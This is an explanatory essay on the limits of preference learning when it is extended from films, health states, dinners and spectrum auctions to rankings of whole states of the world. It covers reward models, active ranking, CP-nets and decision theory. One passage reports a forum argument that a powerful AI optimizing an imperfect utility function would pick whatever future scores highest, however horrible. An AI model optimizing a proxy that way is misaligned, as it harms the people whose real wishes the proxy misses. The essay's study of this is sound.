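# Why preference learning struggles to scale from small explicit domains to preferences over complete states of the world

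## What is preference learning, and what would a preference over a whole state of the world be?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that uses people's comparisons, ratings or choices to infer a ranking of options, or a numerical measure of how much people want them. The aim is to predict preferences that nobody has yet observed. Streaming services use it to suggest films, search engines to order results, and AI companies to train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In each case, a person can inspect the options, or a manageable description captures what matters about them.

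A complete state of the world, or world-state, is a description that specifies everything a person might care about, including who is alive and how they live, what the laws are, and whether a particular friendship lasts. An AI system that acted widely on people's behalf would change many of these things at once, so a ranking of the world-states it could bring about seems like the natural guide for its actions. Whether the methods that work for films could ever produce such a ranking is partly a statistical question and partly a philosophical one.

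### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats two features of a preference as essential: it belongs to an agent, either a person or a group, and it compares one item with another, unlike the judgement that something is simply good.

Alice's preferences over a set of options can be written as a relation, where x ≽ y means that she considers x at least as good as y. The relation is complete if, for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both, in which case she is indifferent between them. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. If Alice prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, her preferences violate transitivity, and no ranking of the three drinks fits them.

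A utility function u gives each option a number, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) reviews the standard result that, on a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. One such function sets u(x) to the number of options, including x itself, that Alice considers no better than x. If she prefers x to y, then by transitivity every option counted for y is also counted for x, and x itself is counted only for x, so u(x) is greater than u(y). Infinite sets need further conditions.

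Numbers built this way represent only the order of the options. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 describe the same preferences as 100, 1 and 0, so the relation doesn't show how much more Alice wants the top option than the middle one.

Completeness is a strong demand, and many theorists do not require it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most of them follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in asking only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

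### How a program learns a ranking

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Preference Learning*, call the standard task object ranking. The learner receives a finite set of pairwise comparisons, each a judgement that one option is better than another. It usually also has a list of each option's attributes, such as price, length or genre. From these it must produce a function that ranks any set of options, including new ones. Researchers then measure how far that ranking differs from a reference ranking.

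The comparisons can also come from observed behavior instead of a questionnaire. A search engine can log which results a user clicks, and its designers can assume that she prefers the clicked page to nearby pages she passed over. Because the raw data are choices, inferring preferences from them requires an assumption about how choices relate to preferences, which researchers call a choice model.

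In a small example from Benavoli and Azzimonti, a program has to learn how warm Alice likes her home. The options are the sixteen whole-number temperatures from 10 to 25 °C, which make 120 possible pairs. Alice compares 19 of these pairs, putting 19 degrees above 15, 14 above 13, 13 above 25, and so on. Her utility has three peaks, one each for exercising, working and relaxing. The program must predict her answers to the other 101 pairs. Transitivity settles some of them, since someone who ranks 14 above 13 and 13 above 25 must rank 14 above 25. For the rest, the program relies on its designers' assumption that similar temperatures have similar utilities, so an answer about 20 degrees is evidence about 21. Every method that predicts preferences about new options needs some assumption like this, and the assumption applies to the description of the options.

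Object ranking needs a description of each option. In a related task, label ranking, the options are bare names (train, car, bicycle), and the program predicts how a new person will rank the same fixed list from facts such as their age and occupation. *Learning from preferences*, a survey article, explains that label ranking orders a fixed set of options under varying preferences, while in object ranking the preferences are fixed and the set of options varies. A label ranker has no basis for placing a means of transport that was missing from its list. Nearly every world-state that an AI system could bring about would also be missing from such a list, so a learned ranking of world-states would have to be object ranking, based on some description of each state.

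### Turning inconsistent choices into numbers

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. Random utility models allow for this by adding a random error to the utility of each option at the moment of choice. A person choosing between A and B picks A if u(A) plus its error is larger than u(B) plus its error, so the better option wins more often, but not always. The models differ in the distribution of these errors.

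The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that the errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two of them is also normal, with a standard deviation of σ√2. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, follows from errors with a slightly lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, which gives a simpler formula:

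P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Suppose three films have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for a viewer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she chooses the first over the second with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), which is 0.73. She chooses the second over the third with the same probability, because the formula depends only on the difference in utility. She chooses the first over the third with probability 0.88. Thurstone's formula with σ = 1 gives similar values, 0.76 and 0.92.

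Adding 100 to all three utilities leaves every difference and every probability the same. No number of comparisons could distinguish utilities of 2, 1 and 0 from utilities of 102, 101 and 100, so the zero point is a convention.

Doubling the utilities, however, changes the probabilities. Values of 4, 2 and 0 would give 0.88 for neighbours and 0.98 for the extremes. Choice frequencies thus carry information about strength of preference, which the relation ≽ alone does not. If the viewer picks the first film 73 times in 100, a learner can invert the formula to find the gap in utility, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, or about 1. But this information comes entirely from the assumption about errors. A viewer who never made an error would pick the first film every time, whatever the size of the gap, so her answers would reveal only the order.

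### Reward models

AI companies use the Bradley–Terry formula to train chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people read a request and two candidate answers and mark the answer they like better. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, illustrates this judgement with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he requested from two chatbots in February 2025. Neither poem is right in the way that an answer to "Who is president?" can be, so a reader can only prefer one to the other.

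Engineers then train a neural network, the reward model, which takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number r. They adjust the network to make the following quantity, averaged over all the comparisons, as small as possible:

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person made. Suppose the network scores the two poems 2 and 1. The loss is 0.31 if the reader preferred the first poem and 1.31 if she preferred the second, in which case training pushes the first score down and the second up. In the last step, the engineers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the chatbot itself so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

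A reward model is therefore a learned utility function, with a neural network in place of a formula over a handful of attributes. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that the techniques resemble those for object ranking, except that the options are sequences of states and actions. An early version of the idea was Gerald Tesauro's "comparison training", introduced in 1989 and described in *Learning from preferences*. Tesauro trained a neural network on pairs of states, each labelled to show which state was preferable. Because the network consisted of two identical halves, he could then use one half to score single states. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) places the Bradley–Terry model in one framework with the Elo ratings of chess players and direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

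Tesauro's states were backgammon positions. A position is in a sense a complete state of a very small world, because a short description of it contains everything that matters to the rest of the game. A chatbot's reward model covers a far richer domain, but it scores text. For example, it scores medical advice based on the words, and its inputs don't include what later happens to the patient.

### Options, propositions and worlds

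A represented domain is the set of options that a learner can describe, such as films, temperatures or chatbot answers. Economists commonly take the objects of preference to be bundles of goods, and write each bundle as a list of the number of units of each good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they often work with only two goods, one of which, usually money, stands for all the others. Such a model reduces everything in the world apart from the good under study to one number, which is a sensible simplification for studying the demand for bread.

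Philosophers more often take the objects of preference to be propositions, such as "the bridge is built". A proposition is true or false, and it leaves almost everything else open, including what the bridge costs, who loses a house to it, and whether a war breaks out in the same year. Two propositions can also both be true, whereas a person who picks one film from a list for the evening passes over the others.

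A world-state leaves nothing open that anyone might care about. One can think of it as a proposition so specific that no further detail would matter to anybody, and of an ordinary proposition as the set of all the world-states in which it is true. Jeffrey, in his book *The Logic of Decision*, worked out how the values of the two are related. The value of a proposition X is the average utility of the worlds in which X holds, weighted by how probable each of those worlds is if X is true:

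V(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w), where the sum runs over every world w in which X holds

A toy example with three worlds shows how this works. In the first, a town builds a bridge within budget, and a resident assigns this world a utility of 10. In the second, the town builds the bridge but overspends and closes its clinic, which she assigns a 2. In the third, the town builds no bridge and the clinic stays open, which she assigns a 5. She thinks that if the town builds the bridge, there is a 75% chance it will stay within budget. The value of "the bridge is built" is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, which is more than the 5 she assigns to having no bridge, so she favours building it. If she comes to think the chance is only 25%, the value falls to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 and she opposes the bridge, although her utilities for the three worlds are the same. A learner that recorded only her change of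 verdict could not tell whether her utilities or her beliefs had changed.

We also can't work out the utilities of individual worlds from a judgement about a proposition. A value of 8 for the bridge is consistent with utilities of 10 and 2 for the two bridge worlds, or with 8 for both. Anyone who knows the probabilities and utilities of all the worlds can calculate the value of every proposition, but a few judgements about propositions determine only some averages of those utilities.

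The example also shows that an AI system acting under uncertainty needs to know how large the gaps between worlds are, as well as their order. If the utilities were 10, 9 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 2, the order of the three worlds would be the same. At a 75% chance of staying within budget, the bridge would still have a value of 8, but that would now be less than the alternative's 9. The sizes of the gaps are usually obtained through a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, there is a utility function whose probability-weighted averages rank the gambles as she does. Lambert describes this theorem as the theoretical justification for designers to build reward functions, and doubts that its assumptions hold for the people whose judgements go into RLHF. The zero point is still arbitrary, as in the Bradley–Terry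 model. Jeffrey set it at the value of a proposition that is certain to be true, since learning it is neither good news nor bad.

The three worlds in the example are themselves propositions, each covering many possible worlds. "The town builds the bridge, overspends and closes its clinic" leaves open who falls ill that year and whether the next council reopens the clinic, so the resident's utility of 2 for it is already an average over a vast number of more specific possibilities. The same is true of any alternative a person could read in a survey.

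### Where the question came from

The idea of extending preference learning this far grew out of early discussions of AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI*, introduced the field's methods to readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He hoped the methods would clarify "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Muehlhauser divided the work into acquiring preferences, modelling them, representing them and reasoning with them, and he raised the problem of size under representation. "We face an exponential number of choices," he wrote, and users cannot compare every pair. Thirty yes-or-no attributes, for example, produce more than a billion options. He answered that people often choose by a few attributes, such as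 cost and colour, which makes compact representations possible.

One commenter on the tutorial objected that none of this could be precise enough, and that an imperfect utility function is, for this purpose, essentially an arbitrary one. Another replied that an imperfect function might still be close enough to leave the world only slightly worse than it could have been. The objector answered that people judge how closely a stated goal matches their wishes by the futures they can imagine, while a powerful AI would test the goal against every future it could bring about and select whichever scored highest, however horrible. His argument depends on the AI searching a very wide range of options. It has little force against a program that picks among a hundred films, where a small error in the utilities usually means the viewer gets a slightly less enjoyable film. A third commenter suspected that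 he could form preferences only "between maps, not territories", that is, between his own simplified pictures of the world and not between states of the world itself.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) framed the difficulty as a question about data. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in a video, but a program can learn to recognise them from labelled images. Perhaps a program could learn what is valuable in the same way, from labelled outcomes. Soares asked what the counterpart of an image would be: "What are outcomes? What format would a value-learning data set come in?" He pictured a system that builds a causal model of its universe, uses the model to predict the results of its possible actions, and takes the action with the highest-rated result. Training data would have to change the ratings of outcomes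 inside that model. A person can label an image as "cat" by looking at it, but nobody can look at an outcome in this sense, and its format depends on how the system models the world.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption that AI systems should work from people's preferences at all. They argue that the dominant approach in the field, which they call preferentist, assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that human rationality consists in satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that aligning AI systems with someone's preferences will make those systems safe.

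Learning a ranking of world-states is harder than learning a ranking of films for several reasons. There are far more states than anyone could compare, so a learner would have to infer nearly all of the ranking from a few answers and some assumptions about the ranking's structure. People may not have settled preferences over whole states, and their choices reflect errors and biases as well as what they want. Any description of a state that is short enough to use may omit something people care about. The states that a powerful system could bring about may also look nothing like the ones people have compared. Finally, the terms of the description may change as the system's model of the world improves. Soares imagines a machine that learns to make diamond, described in terms of atoms, and then adopts a physics in which atoms are no longer basic.

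## How can a few hundred answers rank millions of options?

Three yes-or-no attributes describe eight options, and twenty describe 1,048,576. Nobody could compare a million options pair by pair, and there are far more world-states than that. Yet economists and computer scientists regularly rank very large sets of options after asking each person a few dozen or a few hundred questions. They can do this because they assume that the ranking has a simple structure, so one answer determines many others.

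### The minimum number of answers

A set of n options has n! possible orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Eight options, for example, have 40,320. The question "Is A better than B?" has two possible answers, and the less helpful one leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible. Halving 40,320 fifteen times leaves more than one, so a learner may need sixteen answers. In general, the minimum number of answers needed in the worst case is at least log₂(n!), rounded up. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, note that ordinary sorting methods come close to this minimum.

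Ranking the million options made by twenty attributes takes at least about 19.5 million answers. A person who gave one every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than six years. Each further attribute doubles the number of options and slightly more than doubles the number of answers, so thirty attributes need about 31 billion answers. Finding only the best option takes fewer answers, but twenty attributes still require 1,048,575, because every other option has to lose at least one comparison.

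These figures apply when any order of the options is possible. A learner who can rule out most orders in advance needs far fewer answers.

### Placing options on a map

Jamieson and Nowak calculated how much one kind of structure reduces the number of answers needed. For example, 1,000 songs might be placed on a map so that similar songs lie close together. A listener has an ideal point on the map, and she prefers whichever of any two songs is closer to it. The learner knows where the songs are but not where her ideal point is.

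A straight line runs midway between any two songs. When the listener says which song she prefers, she reveals which side of that line her ideal is on. Each further answer narrows the area where her ideal could be. Once no other midway line crosses that area, the learner can work out all of her remaining answers without asking.

The midway lines divide the map into about 125 billion regions, each corresponding to one possible ranking. That is a tiny share of all the ways to order 1,000 songs, a total with 2,568 digits, so the minimum number of answers needed to find the ranking drops from 8,530 to 37.

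The same reasoning works in a space with any number of dimensions, d. Jamieson and Nowak show that the number of possible rankings grows like n²ᵈ, so the minimum number of answers grows like 2d log₂ n. Their algorithm takes the options one at a time, in random order, and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers don't already determine the result. When all the possible rankings are equally likely, the average number of questions is at most a constant multiple of d log n. For a million options in a space of twenty dimensions, their formula gives a minimum of roughly 720 answers, compared with 19.5 million when there is no structure.

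This saving depends on choosing the questions well. The region that contains the listener's ideal is bordered by at least d lines, and a learner who picks pairs at random has to ask about the pair behind each one. With 1,000 songs on a flat map, there are 499,500 pairs, and the learner would need to ask about roughly 353,000 of them to have an even chance of determining the ranking. By contrast, an optician who understands how prescriptions are related can find a good one among millions with a handful of well-chosen "better or worse?" questions.

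The result also depends on the map. In the earlier example, Alice's preferences over home temperatures had three peaks, so no single ideal point could reproduce her ranking. Jamieson and Nowak offer a second algorithm for cases where the map fits only roughly or people sometimes answer wrongly. It needs on the order of d log² n answers and finds a ranking that is probably close to the right one. But if the space has almost as many dimensions as there are options, all n! orders become possible again and the map no longer reduces the number of answers needed.

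### A questionnaire with 3,125 states of health

Health economists have used the same idea for years to measure how bad different kinds of ill health are. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire with five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, so a five-digit code describes a state of health. Someone in state 21111 has slight trouble walking and no other problems, and someone in state 55555 has the worst level on every dimension. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 such states, and one person would have to give almost 32,000 answers to sort them.

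Researchers use interviews with the public to give each state a value, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* explains that these values go into quality-adjusted life-years, which health systems use to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. For England, *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports on 996 people who each completed ten time trade-offs and seven choices between two states. In a time trade-off, a person decides how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state described. If she says seven, she has given the state a value of 0.7.

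The standard interview protocol covers 86 states by time trade-off and 196 pairs of states by choice, according to Yang, Purba and colleagues (2021). Even if no state appeared twice, people would directly judge only 478 of the 3,125 states.

An additive model supplies the rest. It starts from 1 and subtracts a penalty for each problem:

value(state) = 1 − (mobility penalty + self-care penalty + activities penalty + pain penalty + anxiety penalty)

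Each dimension has four levels worse than "no problems", so the model has 5 × 4 = 20 penalties to estimate. Suppose slight mobility problems lower a state's value by 0.05 and moderate pain lowers it by 0.08. State 21131 then has a value of 1 − 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.87, even if nobody has judged it. In the English results, problems with pain and anxiety had the largest penalties, and state 55555 had a value of −0.285, which is worse than being dead.

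These values describe an average over the public. Each person gave only seventeen answers, far too few to reveal her own ranking. The researchers pooled nearly 17,000 answers from people who may disagree with one another.

The additive assumption seems even more powerful when researchers add a sixth dimension, called a "bolt-on". The number of states rises from 3,125 to 15,625, but the model needs only four more penalties. This works if the first twenty penalties stay the same and if a problem in the new dimension lowers a state's value by the same amount whatever else is wrong with the patient.

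*An Exploratory Study to Test the Impact on Three “Bolt-On” Items* gives reasons to doubt both conditions. Its 300 UK respondents valued health states with and without information about vision, hearing or tiredness, each at three levels of severity. Adding the worst level of any of the three significantly lowered the value of a mild state. Only the worst level of vision did so for a moderate state, and none did for a severe state. A sample this size could easily miss a real effect, so the results don't prove that blindness makes life no worse for someone who is already very ill. But an additive model requires each problem to lower the value by the same amount in all three states, and the data fit that poorly.

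The study also found that people gave the moderate state a higher value when its description added that hearing was normal. Perhaps some had not assumed normal hearing when the description didn't mention it. If so, the penalties for the original five dimensions reflected people's guesses about attributes that the questionnaire left out, and those penalties would change when researchers specified the attributes.

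If adding a dimension changes the old penalties, each new combination of dimensions needs a fresh set of interviews. *Valuation of Multidimensional Health States With a Bolt-On* explores a shortcut that reuses the weights already estimated for the core dimensions and adjusts them with a scaling factor. Another approach is to let dimensions interact in pairs, which is demanding but possible. Six dimensions form fifteen pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of problems, which adds 240 numbers to the model. *Methods Used to Identify, Test, and Assess Impact on Preferences of Bolt-Ons*, a systematic review, found 28 studies covering 26 bolt-ons, or added dimensions, but only six examined how a bolt-on affected people's preferences.

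### Preferences with all else equal

People often find it easier to state a preference without attaching a number to it, such as a penalty. When the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson told his wife that a round table was better than a square one, he was comparing tables of much the same height, wood and price, not claiming that any round table would beat any square one. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) retell this story in *CP-nets* to introduce a way of building a ranking from such statements. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, records which value of each attribute a person prefers, all else being equal, and which other attributes that preference depends on.

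One of their examples is a dinner with a choice of soup and wine. The diner makes three statements:

- Fish soup is better than vegetable soup.
- With fish soup, white wine is better than red.
- With vegetable soup, red wine is better than white.

The second statement puts fish soup with white wine above fish soup with red. The first puts fish soup with red wine above vegetable soup with red wine, because those two dinners differ only in the soup. The third puts vegetable soup with white wine last, so the three statements together rank all four dinners.

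The saving grows with the number of attributes. If a person's preference about each of twenty yes-or-no attributes depends on at most two others, 20 × 4 = 80 statements are enough to cover a million options.

But the resulting ranking usually has gaps. In another of the examples, a man choosing evening dress prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. His best outfit is a black jacket, black trousers and a red shirt. But if the black trousers that go with his black jacket are at the cleaner's, he may have to choose between a black jacket with white trousers and a white jacket with black trousers. His statements don't settle that choice, because each outfit includes one garment he prefers and one he doesn't. He would also have to say how much the jacket matters compared with the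 trousers, which "all else being equal" statements can't express. An AI system choosing between policies would face this kind of trade-off constantly.

Even when the statements settle a comparison, finding the answer can take a lot of computation. To show that one option is better than another, a program has to find a chain of single changes from the worse option to the better one, where some statement ranks each change as an improvement. The chain may have to change the same attribute back and forth many times. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete in general. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and all known methods become impractically slow in the worst cases. Their proof translates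 problems of planning a sequence of actions into comparisons between options.

The comparison is easier for some CP-nets without circular dependencies, but ordinary preferences can have such dependencies. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants meat if the wine is red and red wine if the main course is meat, but fish if the wine is white and white wine if the main course is fish. Her choice of wine and her choice of main course depend on each other, so a CP-net without circular dependencies can't represent her preferences, even though there are only four possible meals.

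A learner starting from scratch must also learn which attributes depend on which. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) measures how much there is to learn using the VC dimension, which here is the largest number of questions that a person could answer in every possible combination without contradicting the model. Answers to those questions give no information about one another, so a high VC dimension means the learner has to ask many questions.

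With n yes-or-no attributes and no limit on dependencies, the VC dimension is 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,048,575 for twenty attributes. A general result in learning theory then implies that no method can guarantee to learn the network with fewer than about 435,000 queries. If each attribute depends on at most k others, the VC dimension is at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1, which is 75 for twenty attributes and k = 2. Limiting dependencies in this way can reduce the number of queries to what a person could answer in a long afternoon.

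The number of answers needed also depends on the kind of question. A membership query asks a person which of two options she prefers. An equivalence query shows her a complete CP-net and asks whether it is correct, and if it isn't, she must give an example that it ranks wrongly. Frédéric Koriche and Bruno Zanuttini had already shown that when a learner can use both kinds of query, the number of answers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Alanazi and colleagues use only membership queries, which they consider easier to put to real users. Their method is close to the best possible for such queries, but they argue that no method limited to membership queries can match the logarithmic growth.

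### Adding up small groups of attributes

Generalised additive utilities combine the numbers of the health questionnaire with the dependencies of a CP-net. The utility of an option is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. For a dinner of three parts, it might be

u(dinner) = f(main course, soup) + g(soup, wine)

The term f can be low when both courses are fish, and g can be high when the wine suits the soup. No term includes both the main course and the wine, so the diner's preferences about one cannot depend directly on the other. An additive utility, like the one for health, is the special case in which each group contains a single attribute.

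Every dinner has a number, so researchers can compare any two with a little addition and see how strongly one is preferred to the other. This avoids the computational difficulty of CP-nets and ranks the pairs that CP-nets leave unranked. However, researchers need information about strength of preference, and they still have to decide which attributes can share a group.

That decision largely determines how much there is to learn. The table below gives the number of quantities a learner would have to estimate for yes-or-no attributes, excluding the arbitrary zero point.

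| Largest group of attributes that can interact | 20 attributes | 200 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One (purely additive) | 20 | 200 |
| Two | 210 | 20,100 |
| Three | 1,350 | 1,333,500 |
| No limit | 1,048,575 | about 10⁶⁰ |

Going from 20 attributes to 200 causes little difficulty if the utility is additive, and is manageable if attributes interact only in pairs. If they interact in groups of three, specifying the utility requires more than a million numbers.

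### Auctions of radio spectrum

Governments that sell radio spectrum have to learn companies' complicated preferences from a limited number of questions. A phone company might pay little for either of two licences in neighbouring regions, but a great deal for both together. It might also have no use for a second licence that covers the same area as the first. In a combinatorial auction, companies therefore bid on bundles of licences, and the government looks for the allocation with the highest total value. With m different licences, there are 2ᵐ possible bundles.

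In 2006 Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that if companies may value bundles in any way at all, any auction that guarantees the best allocation requires bidders to communicate an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of licences.

Suppose a bidder is considering eighteen licences. Any bundle of fewer than nine is worth 0 to her, and any bundle of more than nine is worth 1. A bundle of exactly nine is worth either 0 or 1, depending on which licences it contains. There are 48,620 bundles of nine, and any assignment of 0s and 1s to them is consistent with the rule that an extra licence never lowers a bundle's value. Knowing her value for one of these bundles therefore doesn't help predict her value for another.

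Companies have business plans, so their values follow patterns. Auction designers try to exploit those patterns by asking a limited number of questions and having a program predict the remaining answers. A value query asks what a particular bundle is worth to the bidder. A demand query announces a price for each licence and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023) used only demand queries because they considered value queries too burdensome for bidders. The combinatorial clock auction, the standard format for spectrum sales, also relies on demand queries. Each round, it raises the prices of licences that too many companies want, and large sales can take more than a hundred rounds.

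*Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss et al., 2025) combines the two kinds of question in an auction design called MLHCA. Each bidder first answers 40 demand queries. A separate neural network for each bidder learns to predict her values, and its structure guarantees that adding a licence never lowers the predicted value of a bundle. Each bidder then answers 60 value queries. For most of these, a program calculates which allocation would be best if the networks' predictions were right, and each bidder reports what her share of it is worth to her. Her answer is then used to correct her network.

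The researchers tested this on four simulated markets. The table shows the loss when each bidder answers 100 queries. Loss is the share of the highest possible total value that the final allocation misses.

| Simulated market | Licences | Loss, 100 random value queries | Loss, standard clock rounds | Loss, MLHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 18 | 30.34% | 9.60% | 0.00% |
| Local synergies | 18 | 31.73% | 17.44% | 0.04% |
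| Single region, modelled on the UK | 29, of 3 kinds | 28.56% | 0.37% | 0.00% |
| Many regions, modelled on Canada | 42 kinds, 2 or 3 copies of each | 48.79% | 7.53% | 4.81% |

Recovering 95% of the value from 100 answers per bidder is remarkable, given that the Canadian model has more than 10²⁰ possible bundles. The remaining 5% still matters, since the researchers estimate that two percentage points in the real Canadian auction of 2014 would have been worth over 100 million US dollars.

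Several features of the experiment made the task easier than learning a person's ranking of worlds. The auction only has to find a good allocation, so the order of the thousands of bundles that no one is likely to win doesn't matter. The simulated bidders answered every query truthfully and without error. Soumalias and colleagues also tuned the networks beforehand on other simulated bidders of the same types, so the networks were already well suited to such bidders before the first query. The bidders' values came from formulas with a regular structure. In the market with global synergies, for example, licences interact only in pairs, as in the second row of the earlier table.

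The choice of questions mattered as much here as on the map of songs. In the Canadian model, the researchers trained a network on 60 value queries about random bundles, and it explained 73% of the variation in the values of other random bundles. On the bundles that a bidder would choose to buy at various prices, its predictions were much worse than using their average value for every bundle. Nobody would want most random bundles, so the network learned little from them about the ones that matter. Demand queries have a different weakness, which is that for some sets of bidders, even an unlimited number of them cannot guarantee much more than half of the possible value.

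Bigger auctions need further assumptions. American spectrum sales can involve more than 50 bidders and 1,000 licences, according to *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants* (Maruo and Kashima, 2024). Maruo and Kashima trained the different bidders' networks together, so that one company's answers also informed predictions about similar companies. In simulations with 196 licences and more than 30 bidders, this gave better allocations than training each network separately. Joint training helps to the extent that the bidders are alike.

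### Who could vouch for the structure?

Before asking the first question, someone has to decide which attributes to include and which of them can interact. In a spectrum auction, the government sets the attributes when it publishes the list of licences for sale. That list is complete because the auction sells nothing else.

Even for health, no one has been able to settle the list in this way. *The added value of the cognition, dining, gastrointestinal problems, sleep and tiredness* reports that 38.8% of patients with coeliac disease had no problems on any of the five standard dimensions, but only 7.4% had none when the questionnaire also asked about five more, including meals, sleep and tiredness. Chen and Olsen (2022), in *Extending the EQ-5D*, argue for adding vitality, sleep, personal relationships and social isolation. *Exploring potential EQ-5D bolt-on dimensions with a qualitative approach*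 concludes from interviews in Hong Kong that the right additions may differ between communities. A description of a world-state would have to cover more than health, and leaving out something that people care about can do serious harm if a powerful system acts on the result.

A natural response is to include every attribute that might matter and let the learner find out which ones do. Koriche and Zanuttini's result gives this some support, since the number of questions their method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of attributes, so it can handle thousands of irrelevant ones. But the method relies on equivalence queries, in which the person looks at a complete model of her preferences and either approves it or finds a mistake. She could do that for a dinner menu, but for world-states she would already have to know the answer the learner is meant to find. The method also requires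 someone to choose a limit on how many other attributes each preference depends on.

Independence is harder to confirm than the list. A resident of the town considering a bridge might say that keeping its clinic open is better than closing it, all else being equal. How much better depends on whether the bridge is built, because it could put a hospital on the far bank within ten minutes' drive. If the clinic also competes with the school for nurses and money, she might sometimes prefer to close it. Boutilier and colleagues define a preference as independent only if it stays the same for every setting of the other attributes. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, each preference has 524,288 settings to check, and the point of assuming independence was to avoid asking that many questions.

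Random sampling is a partial solution. If the resident considered 300 settings picked at random and never changed her mind about the clinic, a statistician could be 95% confident that she would change it in no more than about 1% of all settings. That would be good enough for many purposes. However, a system that searches for the best available state does not pick settings at random, and the auction networks did worst on the bundles that bidders would choose. Drawing random settings also requires a complete list of attributes. And to answer each question properly, the resident would have to imagine two complete worlds, identical except for the clinic, and know which she preferred.

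## Do people have preferences over whole states of the world?

A learner that asks fewer questions still depends on there being a ranking to find. Better questions would not help if the resident has no preference between two complete worlds until someone asks her, or if she prefers one on Monday and the other on Thursday.

### Small worlds and the grand world

The statistician Leonard Savage faced this difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), one of the founding works of modern decision theory. In his theory, a person chooses among acts, and each act has a definite consequence in every possible state of the world. Taken literally, this means she considers everything that could happen and makes a single decision, choosing one policy for the rest of her life. Savage thought this was ridiculous as practical advice, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

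People instead divide the "grand world" into "small worlds". In one of Savage's examples, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Owning the convertible is an uncertain prospect, though it looks like a definite outcome. It suits him only if he gets the long holiday in warm countryside that he hopes for, and he would want neither car if illness in the family were about to leave him short of money. Its value to him therefore depends on what he expects from the rest of the world, just as the value of the town's bridge depended on whether it stayed within budget.

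Savage's theory applies to real people only if their small decisions match the decisions they would make about the grand world. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still imply different probabilities from the grand world. He doubted that this would often mislead anyone, but he had no usable test for it and admitted that he could not fully explain how people arrive at their small worlds. So Jones may rank cars with perfect consistency without ranking the complete worlds in which he might own them.

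One reply is that a person can have a preference without being able to work out what it implies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take an example from the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for a short route through a set of cities. Someone could prefer road networks that allow a tour below a certain length, even though checking whether a large network allows one would usually take a great deal of computation. A simple rule might therefore rank worlds that the person holding it could never compare. But she would already have to hold that rule, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider utility functions this hard to compute less plausible as descriptions of people.

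### Gaps in a ranking

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann doubted that even a perfectly rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. He found this requirement, called completeness, the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and proved that a weaker kind of utility function can exist without it. This function gives x a higher number than y whenever a person prefers x to y, but it can also do so when she cannot rank the two. Several such functions may fit her preferences equally well and disagree about the pairs she cannot rank.

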